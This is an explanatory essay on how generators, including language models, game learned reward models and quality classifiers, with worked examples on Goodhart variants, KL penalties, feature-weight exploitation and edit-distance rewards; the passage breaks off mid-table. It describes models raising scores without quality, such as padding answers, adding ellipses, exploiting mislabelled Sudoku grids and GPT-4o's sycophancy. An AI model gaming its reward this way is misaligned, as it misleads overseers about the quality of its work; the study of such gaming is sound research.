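# How generators game learned quality classifiers, and how to prevent it

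## What it means to optimise against a learned quality classifier

A quality classifier is a function, learned from examples, that takes an output (an essay, a proof, an image, a robot's planned movement) and returns a number for how good it is. It is called a reward model in language model research, often a verifier in mathematics, and a fitness function in evolutionary computing. Engineers train one when they cannot write down a rule for what they want and cannot pay a person to judge every output. This number, the classifier score, stands in for true quality, which is what the designer wants, as measured by correctness, human judgement or some other independent standard.

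A generator is any program that produces outputs, such as a language model or an evolutionary search. Optimising against a classifier means changing the generator, or selecting among its outputs, to raise the classifier's score. True quality often rises too, at least for a while. Past some point it can stall or fall while the score keeps rising, because the optimisation has found outputs that have the features the classifier rewards but lack the quality those features used to indicate. This is called gaming, and it doesn't require intent, since even a random search can do it.

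### Where the classifier comes from

The simplest training set for a quality classifier consists of outputs labelled good or bad. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built one for school arithmetic. They sampled 100 solutions per problem from a language model, labelled each solution correct if it reached the right final answer, and trained another model to output the probability that a solution is correct. This labelling was easy but slightly inaccurate, because some solutions reached the right answer by flawed reasoning and were still labelled correct.

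Often nobody can mark a single output right or wrong, but people can still say which of two they prefer. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course on training language models, derives the usual method from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Each output *i* gets a score *r*ᵢ, and the probability that a judge prefers *i* to *j* depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(*i* preferred to *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ)))

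Training adjusts the scoring function to make the choices people made as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change them, and a score of 7 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

Demonstrations can also be used to train a quality classifier. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) fits a logistic regression to distinguish a strong model's responses from a weaker model's, with the strong model, GPT-5.1, serving as the expert. The regression's only inputs are eight numbers for each response, including its length, its mix of topics, and ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from a third model. A fixed list of measurements like this is called a feature map. The more closely a response resembles the expert's on these eight numbers, the higher it scores.

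These training sets record whether a final answer matched, which of two texts someone picked, or whether an expert produced the example, and none of these is a direct measure of quality. A classifier can learn to rely on any feature that correlates with them, including features that have little to do with quality.

### Sorting outputs and steering them

Researchers usually test a classifier by measuring how well it sorts examples held back from training. Wiliński and colleagues tested two classifiers this way, one for responses to adults and one for responses to children, and got areas under the curve of 0.83 and 0.91. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen expert response scores higher than a randomly chosen response from the weaker model, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

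They then used the same classifiers to select responses. For each new prompt, they drew 16 responses from the weaker model and had another language model compare the highest-scoring one with a randomly chosen response from the same 16. The highest-scoring response won 58.2% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, which is better than chance but lower than the sorting figures might suggest. The classifiers had been trained to tell an expert from the weaker model, not to tell that model's better responses from its worse ones. The 16 candidates also resembled one another, which left less to gain by choosing among them.

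That experiment did not change the generator. Once optimisation does change it, the held-out examples no longer represent its outputs. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to this shift. They argue that strong optimisation pushes the generator into regions that the classifier's training data barely covered, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because the classifier approximates a dataset that itself captures human preferences incompletely.

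Ordinary testing can miss the effects of optimising against a learned classifier. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. According to Lambert, one training signal had overpowered the main rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good, and testers in side-by-side trials preferred the new version. Some expert testers said it felt off, but OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy.

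### Three ways to apply pressure

Optimisation pressure is how far selection or training moves the generator from its starting behaviour towards high scores.

Best-of-n draws *n* outputs, scores them all and keeps the top one. The generator doesn't change, and *n* sets the optimisation pressure. If the engineer then trains the generator on the winners, the method becomes rejection sampling. Cobbe and colleagues normally drew 100 solutions per problem and used their verifier to choose one. When they varied the number, accuracy rose up to 400 candidates and then began to fall. They attributed the fall to the risk that a wider search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

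Reinforcement learning changes the generator. It produces outputs, the classifier scores them, and training makes the high scorers more probable. To keep the generator from wandering off altogether, the standard recipe subtracts a penalty for distance from the starting point:

maximise: average score − β × KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far the optimised generator's distribution of outputs has moved from the original generator's. For each output sampled from the optimised generator, we subtract its log probability under the original generator from its log probability under the optimised one, then average the differences. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and large if the optimised generator often produces outputs the original almost never did. For example, if the optimised generator always gives an answer that the original gave 2% of the time, the divergence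 is log 50, or about 3.9 with natural logarithms.

Lambert's *Lecture 10* works through the exact solution to the penalised problem. The solution multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. A large β leaves the generator nearly unchanged, while a small β concentrates probability on the highest-scoring outputs. The problem can also be written with a cap on KL divergence in place of the penalty. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) maximises the score under such a cap, and uses the cap as its measure of pressure for best-of-n as well.

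*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper, points out that the penalty limits the damage a faulty score can do but does not correct the fault. According to Lambert, several recent recipes for training agents have dropped the penalty, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. This is weak evidence about learned classifiers, though, because Lambert links the penalty's shrinking role to the spread of verifiable rewards, such as automatic checks of an answer, which are much less prone to gaming.

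Evolutionary search needs no access to the generator's probabilities or the classifier's internals. It scores a population of candidates, keeps the best, alters them at random, and repeats. Optimisation pressure depends largely on the number of generations, and the basic procedure does not keep the population near its starting point.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran such a search on images, using a neural network's confidence as the fitness function. Against a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, the search took fewer than 50 generations to produce images for each digit that scored at least 99.99% confidence but that no person would recognise as digits. Against a network trained on 1.3 million photographs, the result depended on how the search represented images. Mutating individual pixels reached a median confidence of about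 22% after 20,000 generations. A representation that favours regular patterns reached 88% after 5,000, which is about what natural photographs score.

The patterns contained features that separate a class from other classes, but left out the rest of the object. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water. The same pattern-based representation could produce better images. When people, rather than the network, chose which images should breed, they evolved pictures that both humans and the network could recognise.

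These are old networks, but the method still works on image classifiers. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) reports success rates of up to 75% on two standard sets of small images. Learned scores are now used in robot control too. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) describes planners that search directly for movements that score well on a reward learned from human preferences.

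### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that an observed statistical pattern is liable to break down once people use it "for control purposes". The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that the popular version doesn't distinguish. The examples below apply them to a quality classifier.

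- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. The top scorer among a thousand summaries is probably good, and probably not as good as its score.
- Extremal: at extreme values of the measure, the old relationship no longer holds. A classifier trained on answers of 100 to 400 words rewards length, and the generator starts to write 5,000 words of padding.
- Causal: intervening on the measure, or on something connected to it, breaks the link with the goal. Careful essays tend to cite sources, so adding citations to a careless essay raises its score and leaves it careless.
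- Adversarial: somebody with different goals exploits the measure. A contractor whose pay depends on the score learns which phrases raise it and puts them everywhere.

Regressional error is unavoidable with any inexact measure, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, but in its simplest form it is fairly benign. Suppose true quality and the classifier's error are independent and normally distributed, with equal variance. An output that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point above average in true quality. Harder selection still improves true quality, but only half as much as it raises the score. If true quality falls as selection gets harder, the fall must have another cause. When the search has no goals of its own, that cause is probably extremal error, which occurs when the search reaches outputs unlike the classifier's training examples, where its scores are no longer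 roughly right.

### A worked example with three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to work out by hand, in which a generator has only three possible outputs, here labelled A, B and C.

| Output | Probability | True quality | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

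The score is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature. C has so much of the spurious feature that it scores highest despite being the worst output. Because C is rare, the classifier still looks excellent on the generator's ordinary outputs. Its scores have a correlation of 0.88 with true quality, and it correctly ranks 92% of randomly drawn pairs of different outputs.

Before optimisation, expected true quality is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. Gans shows that as the KL penalty in reinforcement learning weakens, the generator ends up producing C every time, and true quality falls to 0.4.

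The extension to best-of-n is our own calculation, as are the correlation and the ranking figure above. C wins whenever it turns up at least once in *n* draws, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. B wins only if every draw is B, with probability 0.49ⁿ. A wins the rest of the time, with probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ. For *n* = 4 these come to 0.078, 0.058 and 0.865, so expected true quality is

0.9 × 0.865 + 0.6 × 0.058 + 0.4 × 0.078 ≈ 0.84

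and the same sum with the scores in place of the qualities gives 0.61.

| n | A wins | B wins | C wins | Expected score | Expected true quality | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.865 | 0.058 | 0.078 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 0.724 | 0.000 | 0.276 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.867 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 3.10 |

True quality peaks at *n* = 4, and from *n* = 19 onward it is lower than with no selection. The score rises throughout, so someone watching only that column would conclude that quality was steadily improving.

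Expected true quality after n draws is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ, which shows why it rises and then falls. The last term is the quality lost by sometimes getting B instead of A. It roughly halves with each extra draw and is almost zero by the tenth. The middle term shrinks by only 2% per draw, but it keeps shrinking as C becomes more likely to be selected. Early draws therefore help because the classifier correctly prefers A to B, while later draws mainly increase the chance of selecting C, which it wrongly prefers to A.

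The KL-penalised version follows the same pattern. With β at 0.02, expected true quality is 0.85, which is higher than best-of-n reaches at any n in this example. Lowering β to 0.005 reduces it to 0.55.

The rarer C is, the more draws it takes for selection to do damage. If C had a probability of 0.001, with A and B sharing the rest equally, selection would become worse than not selecting at all only at around 360 draws. Rarity also makes the problem harder to find by inspecting the generator beforehand. Even at the original 2%, a reviewer who reads 50 outputs has a 36% chance of not seeing C.

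## How a generator exploits a fixed feature-based model

The simplest kind of quality classifier is a weighted sum. Its feature map φ might record an output's length, its number of citations and its number of spelling mistakes. Training finds a weight θ for each of these numbers, and the score of an output *x* adds up the weighted numbers:

*f*(*x*) = θ·φ(*x*) = θ₁φ₁(*x*) + θ₂φ₂(*x*) + …

The eight-feature regression of Wiliński and colleagues ranks responses this way. Large neural classifiers compute their own features instead of using a hand-written list, but their last step is usually a weighted sum too, so much of what follows applies to them.

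A frozen classifier keeps the same weights while the generator changes. It scores an output only by its features, and each additional unit of feature *j* adds θⱼ to the score, however much of that feature the output already has. A generator can therefore raise the score without raising quality in four ways.

### Four openings

If a classifier scores answers only on length, citations and spelling mistakes, a true answer and a false one that match on those features get the same score. The generator's answers can therefore get worse in any way the features don't measure without losing score. If false answers are slightly easier to make long and well cited, selecting for length and citations will favour them, even though nothing in the score penalises truth directly.

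The model's weights also reflect whatever accompanied quality in the training examples, which may be easier to produce than quality itself. For example, a careful writer has to read a source before citing it, but a generator can add the citation without reading the source. Best-of-n easily produces features that appear often among the draws, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty easily produces features that require only a small shift in the generator's distribution.

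A learned slope continues beyond the range of the training data. If the classifier trained on answers of 100 to 400 words adds 0.5 points for each extra 100 words, length can change the score by at most 1.5 points within that range, but 5,000 words of padding get 23 points more for length than a 400-word answer. The linear form makes this worse because a weighted sum is highest at an edge of the range of features the generator can reach, where training examples are usually scarcest.

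A feature can itself be a learned score. One of the eight numbers in Wiliński and colleagues' regression is a helpfulness rating from another language model. If flattery raises that rating, it also raises the total. Changing the weights can't separate flattery from help, because it only changes how much the whole rating counts. Even a short list of features can be hard to inspect, because one of them may be the output of a large neural network.

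### Ten units of effort

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine that maximises an objective that rises with only some of them. Resources are limited, so past some point raising one attribute means lowering another. If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at the lowest value it can take. Otherwise, the machine could still raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

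To illustrate the effect with our own numbers, suppose a generator has ten units of effort to split between accuracy *a*, polish *p* and sourcing *s*. True quality is √*a* + √*p* + √*s*, so all three matter equally and each has diminishing returns. The classifier score is 0.8*a* + *p*, which leaves sourcing out.

| Accuracy | Polish | Sourcing | Classifier score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
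| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1.8 | 4.83 |
| 3⅓ | 3⅓ | 3⅓ | 6.0 | 5.48 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 7.6 | 5.28 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 9.0 | 4.47 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10.0 | 3.16 |

The even split gives the highest true quality, about 5.5, with a score of 6. A generator that maximises the score puts all ten units into polish, which gives a score of 10 and a quality of 3.2. This is the lowest quality possible when all ten units are used, and putting them all into accuracy or all into sourcing gives the same quality.

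The classifier's score rises all the way to that point. Moving a unit of effort from sourcing to polish always adds a full point, and moving one from accuracy to polish always adds 0.2. The loss in true quality starts small and grows. Starting from the even split, taking the first unit away from sourcing lowers quality by 0.3, while taking the last one lowers it by 1. Going from the even split to the 2–6–2 split raises the score by 27% and lowers quality by less than 4%, a drop that a small human evaluation could easily miss. If a generator starts with too much sourcing, as in the top row, its true quality can improve before it gets worse.

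Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, a content recommender, behaves similarly. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Optimising for revenue and engagement raised the total at first and then lowered it. Optimising for any other pair also ended in a loss.

In the ten-unit example, leaving out sourcing causes less than half of the loss in quality. A classifier that scored √*a* + √*p* would still ignore sourcing, but it would score accuracy and polish correctly. Maximising that score puts five units each into accuracy and polish, for a quality of 4.47. The further fall to 3.16 comes from the linear weights, which give the tenth unit of polish as much credit as the first.

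Adding the missing feature would not be enough. With a score of 0.8*a* + *p* + 0.9*s*, all the effort still goes into polish. With equal weights, every way of dividing the ten units scores 10, including the best and the worst. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. An objective that rises with every attribute people care about, but trades them off at the wrong rates, can lead to any outcome where no attribute can rise without another falling, including the worst of these outcomes. The paper gives the example of a restaurant run by a machine whose objective rises with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some such objectives are highest when satisfaction has been sacrificed completely. The proof shows that these objectives exist but, as the paper notes, not how often training would produce one.

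### When omission does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the harm has no limit, which is roughly that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. In the forthcoming philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that this condition doesn't explain when optimising a stand-in goes wrong.

One problem is that the theorem predicts harm only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and it may not be able to. Neth imagines a world whose value is the sum of its happiness and beauty, and an optimiser that pursues only happiness. The optimiser ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is worse than a start with 3 units of each but better than a start with 2 of each. The other problem is that the condition excludes any measure of value that has a floor, although the same kind of failure occurs with such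 measures.

The ten-unit example supports both objections. Quality there can't fall below zero, so unlimited harm is impossible, yet the worst split of the ten units has the highest score. Whether the generator ends up worse than it began depends on where it began. If it starts by spending one unit on each attribute and leaves seven unused, its quality is 3. Maximising the score raises its quality to 3.16, even though it loses all its accuracy and sourcing.

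Neth proposes replacing the original condition with one called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. Optimisation drives the attribute to its minimum, so when the condition holds, the final state must be worse than the start. In the ten-unit example, the best split without any sourcing has a quality of 4.47. A generator that starts with some sourcing and a quality above 4.47 will therefore end up worse, whatever positive weights the classifier gives to accuracy and polish. Below that level, the outcome depends on the weights. With the weights used here, a generator that starts at a quality of 4 also ends up worse.

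This seems to me the more useful condition, because an engineer can check it for a real classifier by asking whether the best output that entirely lacked the omitted quality would be worse than what the generator produces now. For medical summaries scored without regard to truth, it plainly would be. But these results concern only where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there. They also assume that the attributes compete for a limited resource. If a generator can improve its polish without weakening its sourcing, there is no pressure to reduce sourcing.

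### Where wrong weights come from

The ten-unit example assumed a bad set of weights. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an early account of how training produces such weights. It distinguishes three causes: errors in the labels, accidental correlations in correctly labelled data, and covariate shift, in which the generator moves to outputs unlike those the classifier was trained on. The paper's classifiers were small neural networks without a hand-written feature list, but the generators exploited patterns simple enough to include in such a list.

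Their experiment on label errors used Sudoku, where a program can check whether a grid is valid. They trained a classifier on 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. Of those labelled valid, 500 (0.05% of all the data) were in fact invalid, and these were the only grids in the set that ended in a 7.

The classifier was 99.3% accurate on held-out grids, but it judged all 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7 to be valid. The held-out accuracy could not have revealed this, partly because such grids were so rare, and partly because the held-out set came from the same source and contained the same labelling error, so calling one of those grids valid counted as correct.

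Pang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a generator to complete partly filled grids, with the classifier's estimated probability of validity as the reward. The average reward rose above 0.8, but fewer than 15% of the generator's grids were valid at any point in training. About 85% of its grids ended in 7, compared with 0.1% of the correct completions. A generator that imitated the grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, got 74.7% right, so the labelling error did little harm until a generator was trained to maximise the classifier's score.

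A generator can also exploit a classifier trained on correct labels. In a Chinese-to-English translation task, experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of error, reasonably, since an ellipsis is rarely the mistake in a sentence. A classifier trained on these marks gave ellipses a reward close to the maximum, so the translator could raise its reward by adding them. During training, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters, despite a KL penalty. BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, was 23.1 for the ordinary translator and never exceeded 21.0 for the one trained on this reward.

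Under covariate shift, the generator's outputs fall outside the range of the classifier's training data, so the classifier has to extrapolate. In one summarising task, the classifier judged whether a summary was faithful to its source articles. The shortest summary in its training set had seven tokens (words or pieces of words), but over 90% of the optimised generator's summaries had two or fewer. A summary that short contains almost nothing that could be unfaithful, so the classifier was arguably right about faithfulness, but nothing measured whether the summary was useful.

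### Games scored on 89 features

*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) describes an unusually well-documented case with an explicit feature map. The study aimed to model how people invent playful goals. Online participants explored a simulation of a child's bedroom and made up games to play there, such as throwing balls into a bin from the rug. The researchers translated 98 of these games by hand into short programs that specify the rules and scoring.

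The classifier is a weighted sum of 89 features. Some measure the size and depth of the program, while others flag redundant conditions or check whether the game uses every object it defines. Two features compare the game's conditions with recordings of people playing in the room, as a rough test of whether the game is physically possible. Five come from models that estimate how typical a program is by counting how often each run of five symbols occurs in the human games.

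To learn the weights, Davidson and colleagues needed bad games as well as good ones. They took each human game, deleted a random branch of its program and let the grammar regrow something random in its place. Doing this 1,024 times per game gave 100,352 corrupted games. Training then minimised, for each human game *g*⁺ and a set of corrupted games *g*⁻,

−log [ e^*f*(*g*⁺) / (e^*f*(*g*⁺) + Σ e^*f*(*g*⁻)) ]

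This loss is small when the human game scores well above all the corrupted ones.

They chose the features iteratively. After fitting the weights, they looked at the corrupted games with the highest scores, added features for the flaws they found, and dropped features whose weights were close to zero. They added more features after seeing the generator's output. Some early games were incoherent. For example, a game might end after five throws of a ball but award points only for blocks on the desk. New features checked whether the parts of a game referred to the same objects and actions.

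The generator was an evolutionary search called MAP-Elites, which keeps many different solutions instead of a single best one. It sorts programs into 2,000 cells according to the kinds of activity in the game, how many there are, and whether the game needs setting up. The researchers had tried using edit distance to recognise kinds of activity, but found it easy to game. Each newly altered program takes its cell if the cell is empty or it outscores the program already there. The search started from random programs, not from human games, and considered about 6.1 million candidates. The researchers kept only games that also passed 21 basic checks, which every human game passes.

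The search succeeded by the classifier's scores. Of the 2,000 games, 1,889 scored higher than the lowest-scoring human game, and exactly half scored higher than the median human game. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2025 gives the same figures.

Human raters were less impressed. Only 47 of the 2,000 cells contain a human game. Davidson and colleagues asked 100 people to rate human games, generated games from the same cells, and generated games from cells with no human example. The raters did not know which was which. These are the average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5:

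| Rating | Human games | Generated, cell has a human game | Generated, cell has no human game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

Generated games from the same cells as human games did about as well as the human ones. Those from the other cells, which make up nearly 98% of the archive, were clearly worse on all three ratings, even after the researchers excluded the group's ten lowest-scoring games because their scores were so far below the rest. The human games were still ahead of this group when Davidson and colleagues adjusted statistically for the classifier score. So at equal scores, a game unlike any human example tended to be worse than a human one, as one would expect if the search had found weaknesses in the classifier.

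The score was still informative, since higher-scoring games were, on average, easier to understand, more fun to play and more human-like, even among games from cells with no human example. Raters also found higher-scoring games less difficult and, over the whole sample, less creative. Agreement between raters was low. The researchers did not have people rate games from earlier in the search, so nobody knows whether true quality ever fell as the score rose. The ratings do show that the score overstated the quality of games far from the human examples.

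This case shows several of the four openings. To test the effect of omission, Davidson and colleagues removed the two features based on recorded play, refitted the weights and ran the search again. In the original archive, 75.75% of games consisted entirely of parts that at least one person had carried out in the recordings. Without the two features, the figure fell to 29.20%. This comparison somewhat overstates the full classifier's advantage, because the test uses the same recordings as the two features. Removing the coherence features instead lowered the figure to 61.2%, and in that case the test was more independent of the removed features.

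The feature with the largest weight was one of the five typicality scores, so the search was partly optimising against a small learned model inside the larger one. That may help explain why the highest-scoring games were mostly simple throwing games, the most common type in the human set. The researchers suggest that simplicity also played a part, since a short program has fewer places for a flaw. Raising the score by increasing a feature without limit was probably less of a problem, because most features are yes-or-no answers or proportions, which can't exceed 1.

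An ordinary held-out test did not reveal the problem. When Davidson and colleagues trained the classifier on 78 of the human games and scored the other 20, the average scores of the two sets were almost identical, at 36.58 and 36.55. All 20 held-out games were made by people, unlike many of the games the search later found.

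## Edit distance as a worked example

Edit distance is simple enough to compute by hand, so we can work out exactly what a generator gains from each trick. Researchers have also used it, or close variants of it, in rewards for models that repair code or transcribe scanned documents.

### Computing the distance

The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Suppose a loop in a program should run while `i<=n`, but the programmer wrote `i<n`, so it stops one step early. To compare the two strings, let D(*p*, *q*) be the distance between the first *p* characters of the faulty one and the first *q* characters of the correct one. If *p* or *q* is zero, D is the larger of the two, because every character has to be inserted or deleted. Otherwise D(*p*, *q*) is the smallest of

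- D(*p* − 1, *q*) + 1, which deletes a character;
- D(*p*, *q* − 1) + 1, which inserts one;
- D(*p* − 1, *q* − 1) + *c*, where *c* is 0 if the two current characters match and 1 if one has to replace the other.

Filling in the values row by row gives this table:

| | (empty) | `i` | `<` | `=` | `n` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| `i` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `<` | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
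| `n` | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom right cell holds the edit distance, which is 1. Both strings end in `n`, so that cell copies the 1 diagonally above it, which counts the insertion of `=`.

Longer strings have larger distances, so most rewards use edit similarity instead, which is one minus the distance divided by the length of the longer string. Here the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

A reward can use edit distance to encourage closeness to a reference answer, novelty (difference from existing outputs), or minimal changes to an existing text. A generator can game the first by copying, the second by padding, and the third by leaving the text unchanged.

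### Closeness to a reference

If the faulty loop is inside a 200-character function, the correct version, which is the reference, has 201 characters. A generator that returns the faulty function unchanged gets an edit similarity of 1 − 1/201 = 0.995. A generator that correctly rewrites the function in a different style might produce code that is 120 edits from the reference. If that code is at most 201 characters long, its similarity is 1 − 120/201 = 0.40.

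A classifier that scores 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × fluency gives the bug 1.00 and the working rewrite 0.58 if both get full marks for fluency.

Ordinary training data could easily produce a weight like that. A hypothetical dataset might contain 1,000 patches that programmers submitted, each compared with the version the project finally adopted. Of these, 800 are within a few characters of the adopted version, and 90% of them work. The other 200 are far from it, and 40% of them work. A classifier that used only closeness would get 84% of these patches right, so training would probably give closeness a large weight. Nobody submits an empty patch, so the data contain no example of a faulty function returned unchanged and labelled bad.

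Copying is also safer than attempting the repair. A generator that copies scores 0.995 every time, while one that attempts the repair scores 1 if it matches the reference exactly and less if it doesn't. If its failed attempts average ten edits from the reference, it has to match the reference more than 90% of the time to score higher on average than it would by copying. A weak generator trained on this reward would therefore learn to leave bugs unfixed.

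The same thing happens in prose. "The patch is safe" and "The patch is unsafe" differ by two characters out of 19, which gives them a similarity of 0.89.

### Why it stays in use

Despite these problems, edit similarity is used as a reward, mainly because it gives partial credit. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model to fix reported bugs, using past fixes from GitHub as references. An output in the wrong format earned −1. Any other output earned a score between 0 and 1 for the similarity between the model's patch and the developer's. They measured similarity with a standard Python routine that looks for matching stretches of text. It isn't Levenshtein distance, but it has much the same strengths and weaknesses.

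They also trained a version that earned 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. Its average reward was still about zero when training ended, because real fixes vary too much for a model to match the developer's exactly. The graded reward led to better repairs. When given the right files, the model trained on it fixed 34.8% of the 500 problems in a standard benchmark, compared with 29.6% for a version trained by imitation.

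*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner experiment, in which the task was to produce a particular 68-character film quotation. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, produced it 0.48% of the time before training. Reinforcement learning raised that to 10% with an all-or-nothing reward and to 48.8% with edit similarity as a partial-credit reward. But a larger model that never produced the quotation before training still never produced it after training with either reward.

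Another drawback of edit similarity is that it gave fewer exact matches than the all-or-nothing reward when Clay and colleagues started from a version of the small model that already produced the quotation fairly often. They suspect that it offers too little incentive to correct the last errors. The scoring is consistent with that explanation. The target spells "you're" without its apostrophe, and an output that includes the apostrophe scores 0.986, so removing it adds less than 0.015 to the score.

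Edit distance is also quick to compute. Comparing two 200-character functions means filling in a table of about 40,000 cells, which takes a fraction of a second. Running a project's tests means building the project first, and many old projects no longer build. According to *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report on training a family of reasoning models, this difficulty had limited earlier work that ran the generated code to about 10,000 distinct training problems.

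Their own reward for code repair doesn't run the code either. It gives 1 to a patch that matches the developer's, −1 to one that a program cannot parse, and 0 to one that leaves the original code as it was. For everything else they compared two options. One was lexical similarity, which compares the text of the patches. The other was semantic similarity, for which they asked a 72-billion-parameter model whether the two patches were equivalent and used the probability it gave to "yes". They also tried setting any similarity below 0.5 to zero. These are the shares of benchmark problems that the resulting models solved, averaged over four runs:

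| Reward | Correct files supplied | Model's own search for the files |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 41.7% | 38.8% |
| Lexical | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Lexical, zero below 0.5 | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Semantic | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Semantic, zero below 0.5 | 42.9% | 42.1% |

Wang, Lee and colleagues conclude that semantic similarity is the better reward and that lexical similarity is unreliable below 0.5. Both conclusions are plausible, since two patches that share less than half their text may be equivalent or unrelated. But the cut-off improved the lexical reward by only 0.2 and 0.4 points, and the semantic reward beat the plain lexical one by 0.4 and 1.1 points. I would treat the table as evidence that lexical similarity is a usable reward, but as weak evidence about what to replace it with.

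Neither of these code-repair projects reports that its model learned to copy. The rule that gives unchanged code a zero would prevent the simplest form of copying, and so would comparing patches.

### Novelty

A novelty reward instead increases with edit distance. Adding a 200-character comment to a working 200-character program gives a distance of 200. The longer text has 400 characters, so the normalised distance is 0.5, even though the program does exactly what it did before. A 1,800-character comment raises the normalised distance to 0.9, and without the division by length, the distance could grow without limit.

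This sort of padding has happened in practice, although with a different measure of distance. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model trained on school arithmetic with one reward for a correct final answer and another for diversity among its responses. The diversity reward compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The model learned to answer correctly and then add random or irrelevant text, which raised the diversity reward.

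The researchers tried to stop this by multiplying the diversity reward by a measure of how closely the response resembled the question. The model then followed its correct answers with random text that was superficially related to the question. The problem did not appear when the reward came from a learned model that scored the whole response, rather than from a program that checked the final answer, because the padding then lowered the score.

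This is the clearest documented case of gaming among the novelty studies discussed here. It weakens the idea that edit distance fails only because it compares characters, since a measure built to capture meaning could be gamed in the same way.

The evidence on trivial rewording, such as renaming variables, consists of precautions. *CreativeBench* (2026), a test of creativity in programming, scores novelty partly by the overlap between four-character sequences. Its appendix discusses the risk that renaming, reformatting or new comments could raise the score. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which trains language models to give more varied responses, warns that wordy or superficially different responses can exploit a reward for diversity alone.

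### Size of change

Sometimes a small change is part of what the designer wants. Programmers have to review every line that a coding model changes, and models often change too many. In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) studied models editing functions that other models had written. In one case, a model that was asked to make a specific change also renamed the variable `tmp_dir` to `td`. Prompting the model to change only what was necessary did not reliably help.

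If a reward depends only on how small the changes are, a generator can maximize it by changing nothing. To prevent this, Zhong and colleagues measured the size of each edit relative to the developer's edit for the same task and multiplied the result by a score for whether the code worked.

The size of an edit, *S*, is (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1), and the similarity reward is

*R*(similarity) = 1 / (1 + 0.33 × *S*(model) / *S*(developer))

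The execution reward gives 0.2 if the code builds, up to 0.4 for passing tests the function already passed, and up to 0.4 for passing tests it used to fail. The total reward is the product of the two.

The faulty loop, written here with spaces, uses `i < n`. The developer inserted one character on one line, so *S*(developer) = 2 × 2 = 4. Because the values are whole numbers, `i < n + 1` is also a correct fix. It inserts four characters, so its size is 5 × 2 = 10.

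| Output | Similarity reward | Execution reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's fix, `i <= n` | 0.752 | 1.0 | 0.752 |
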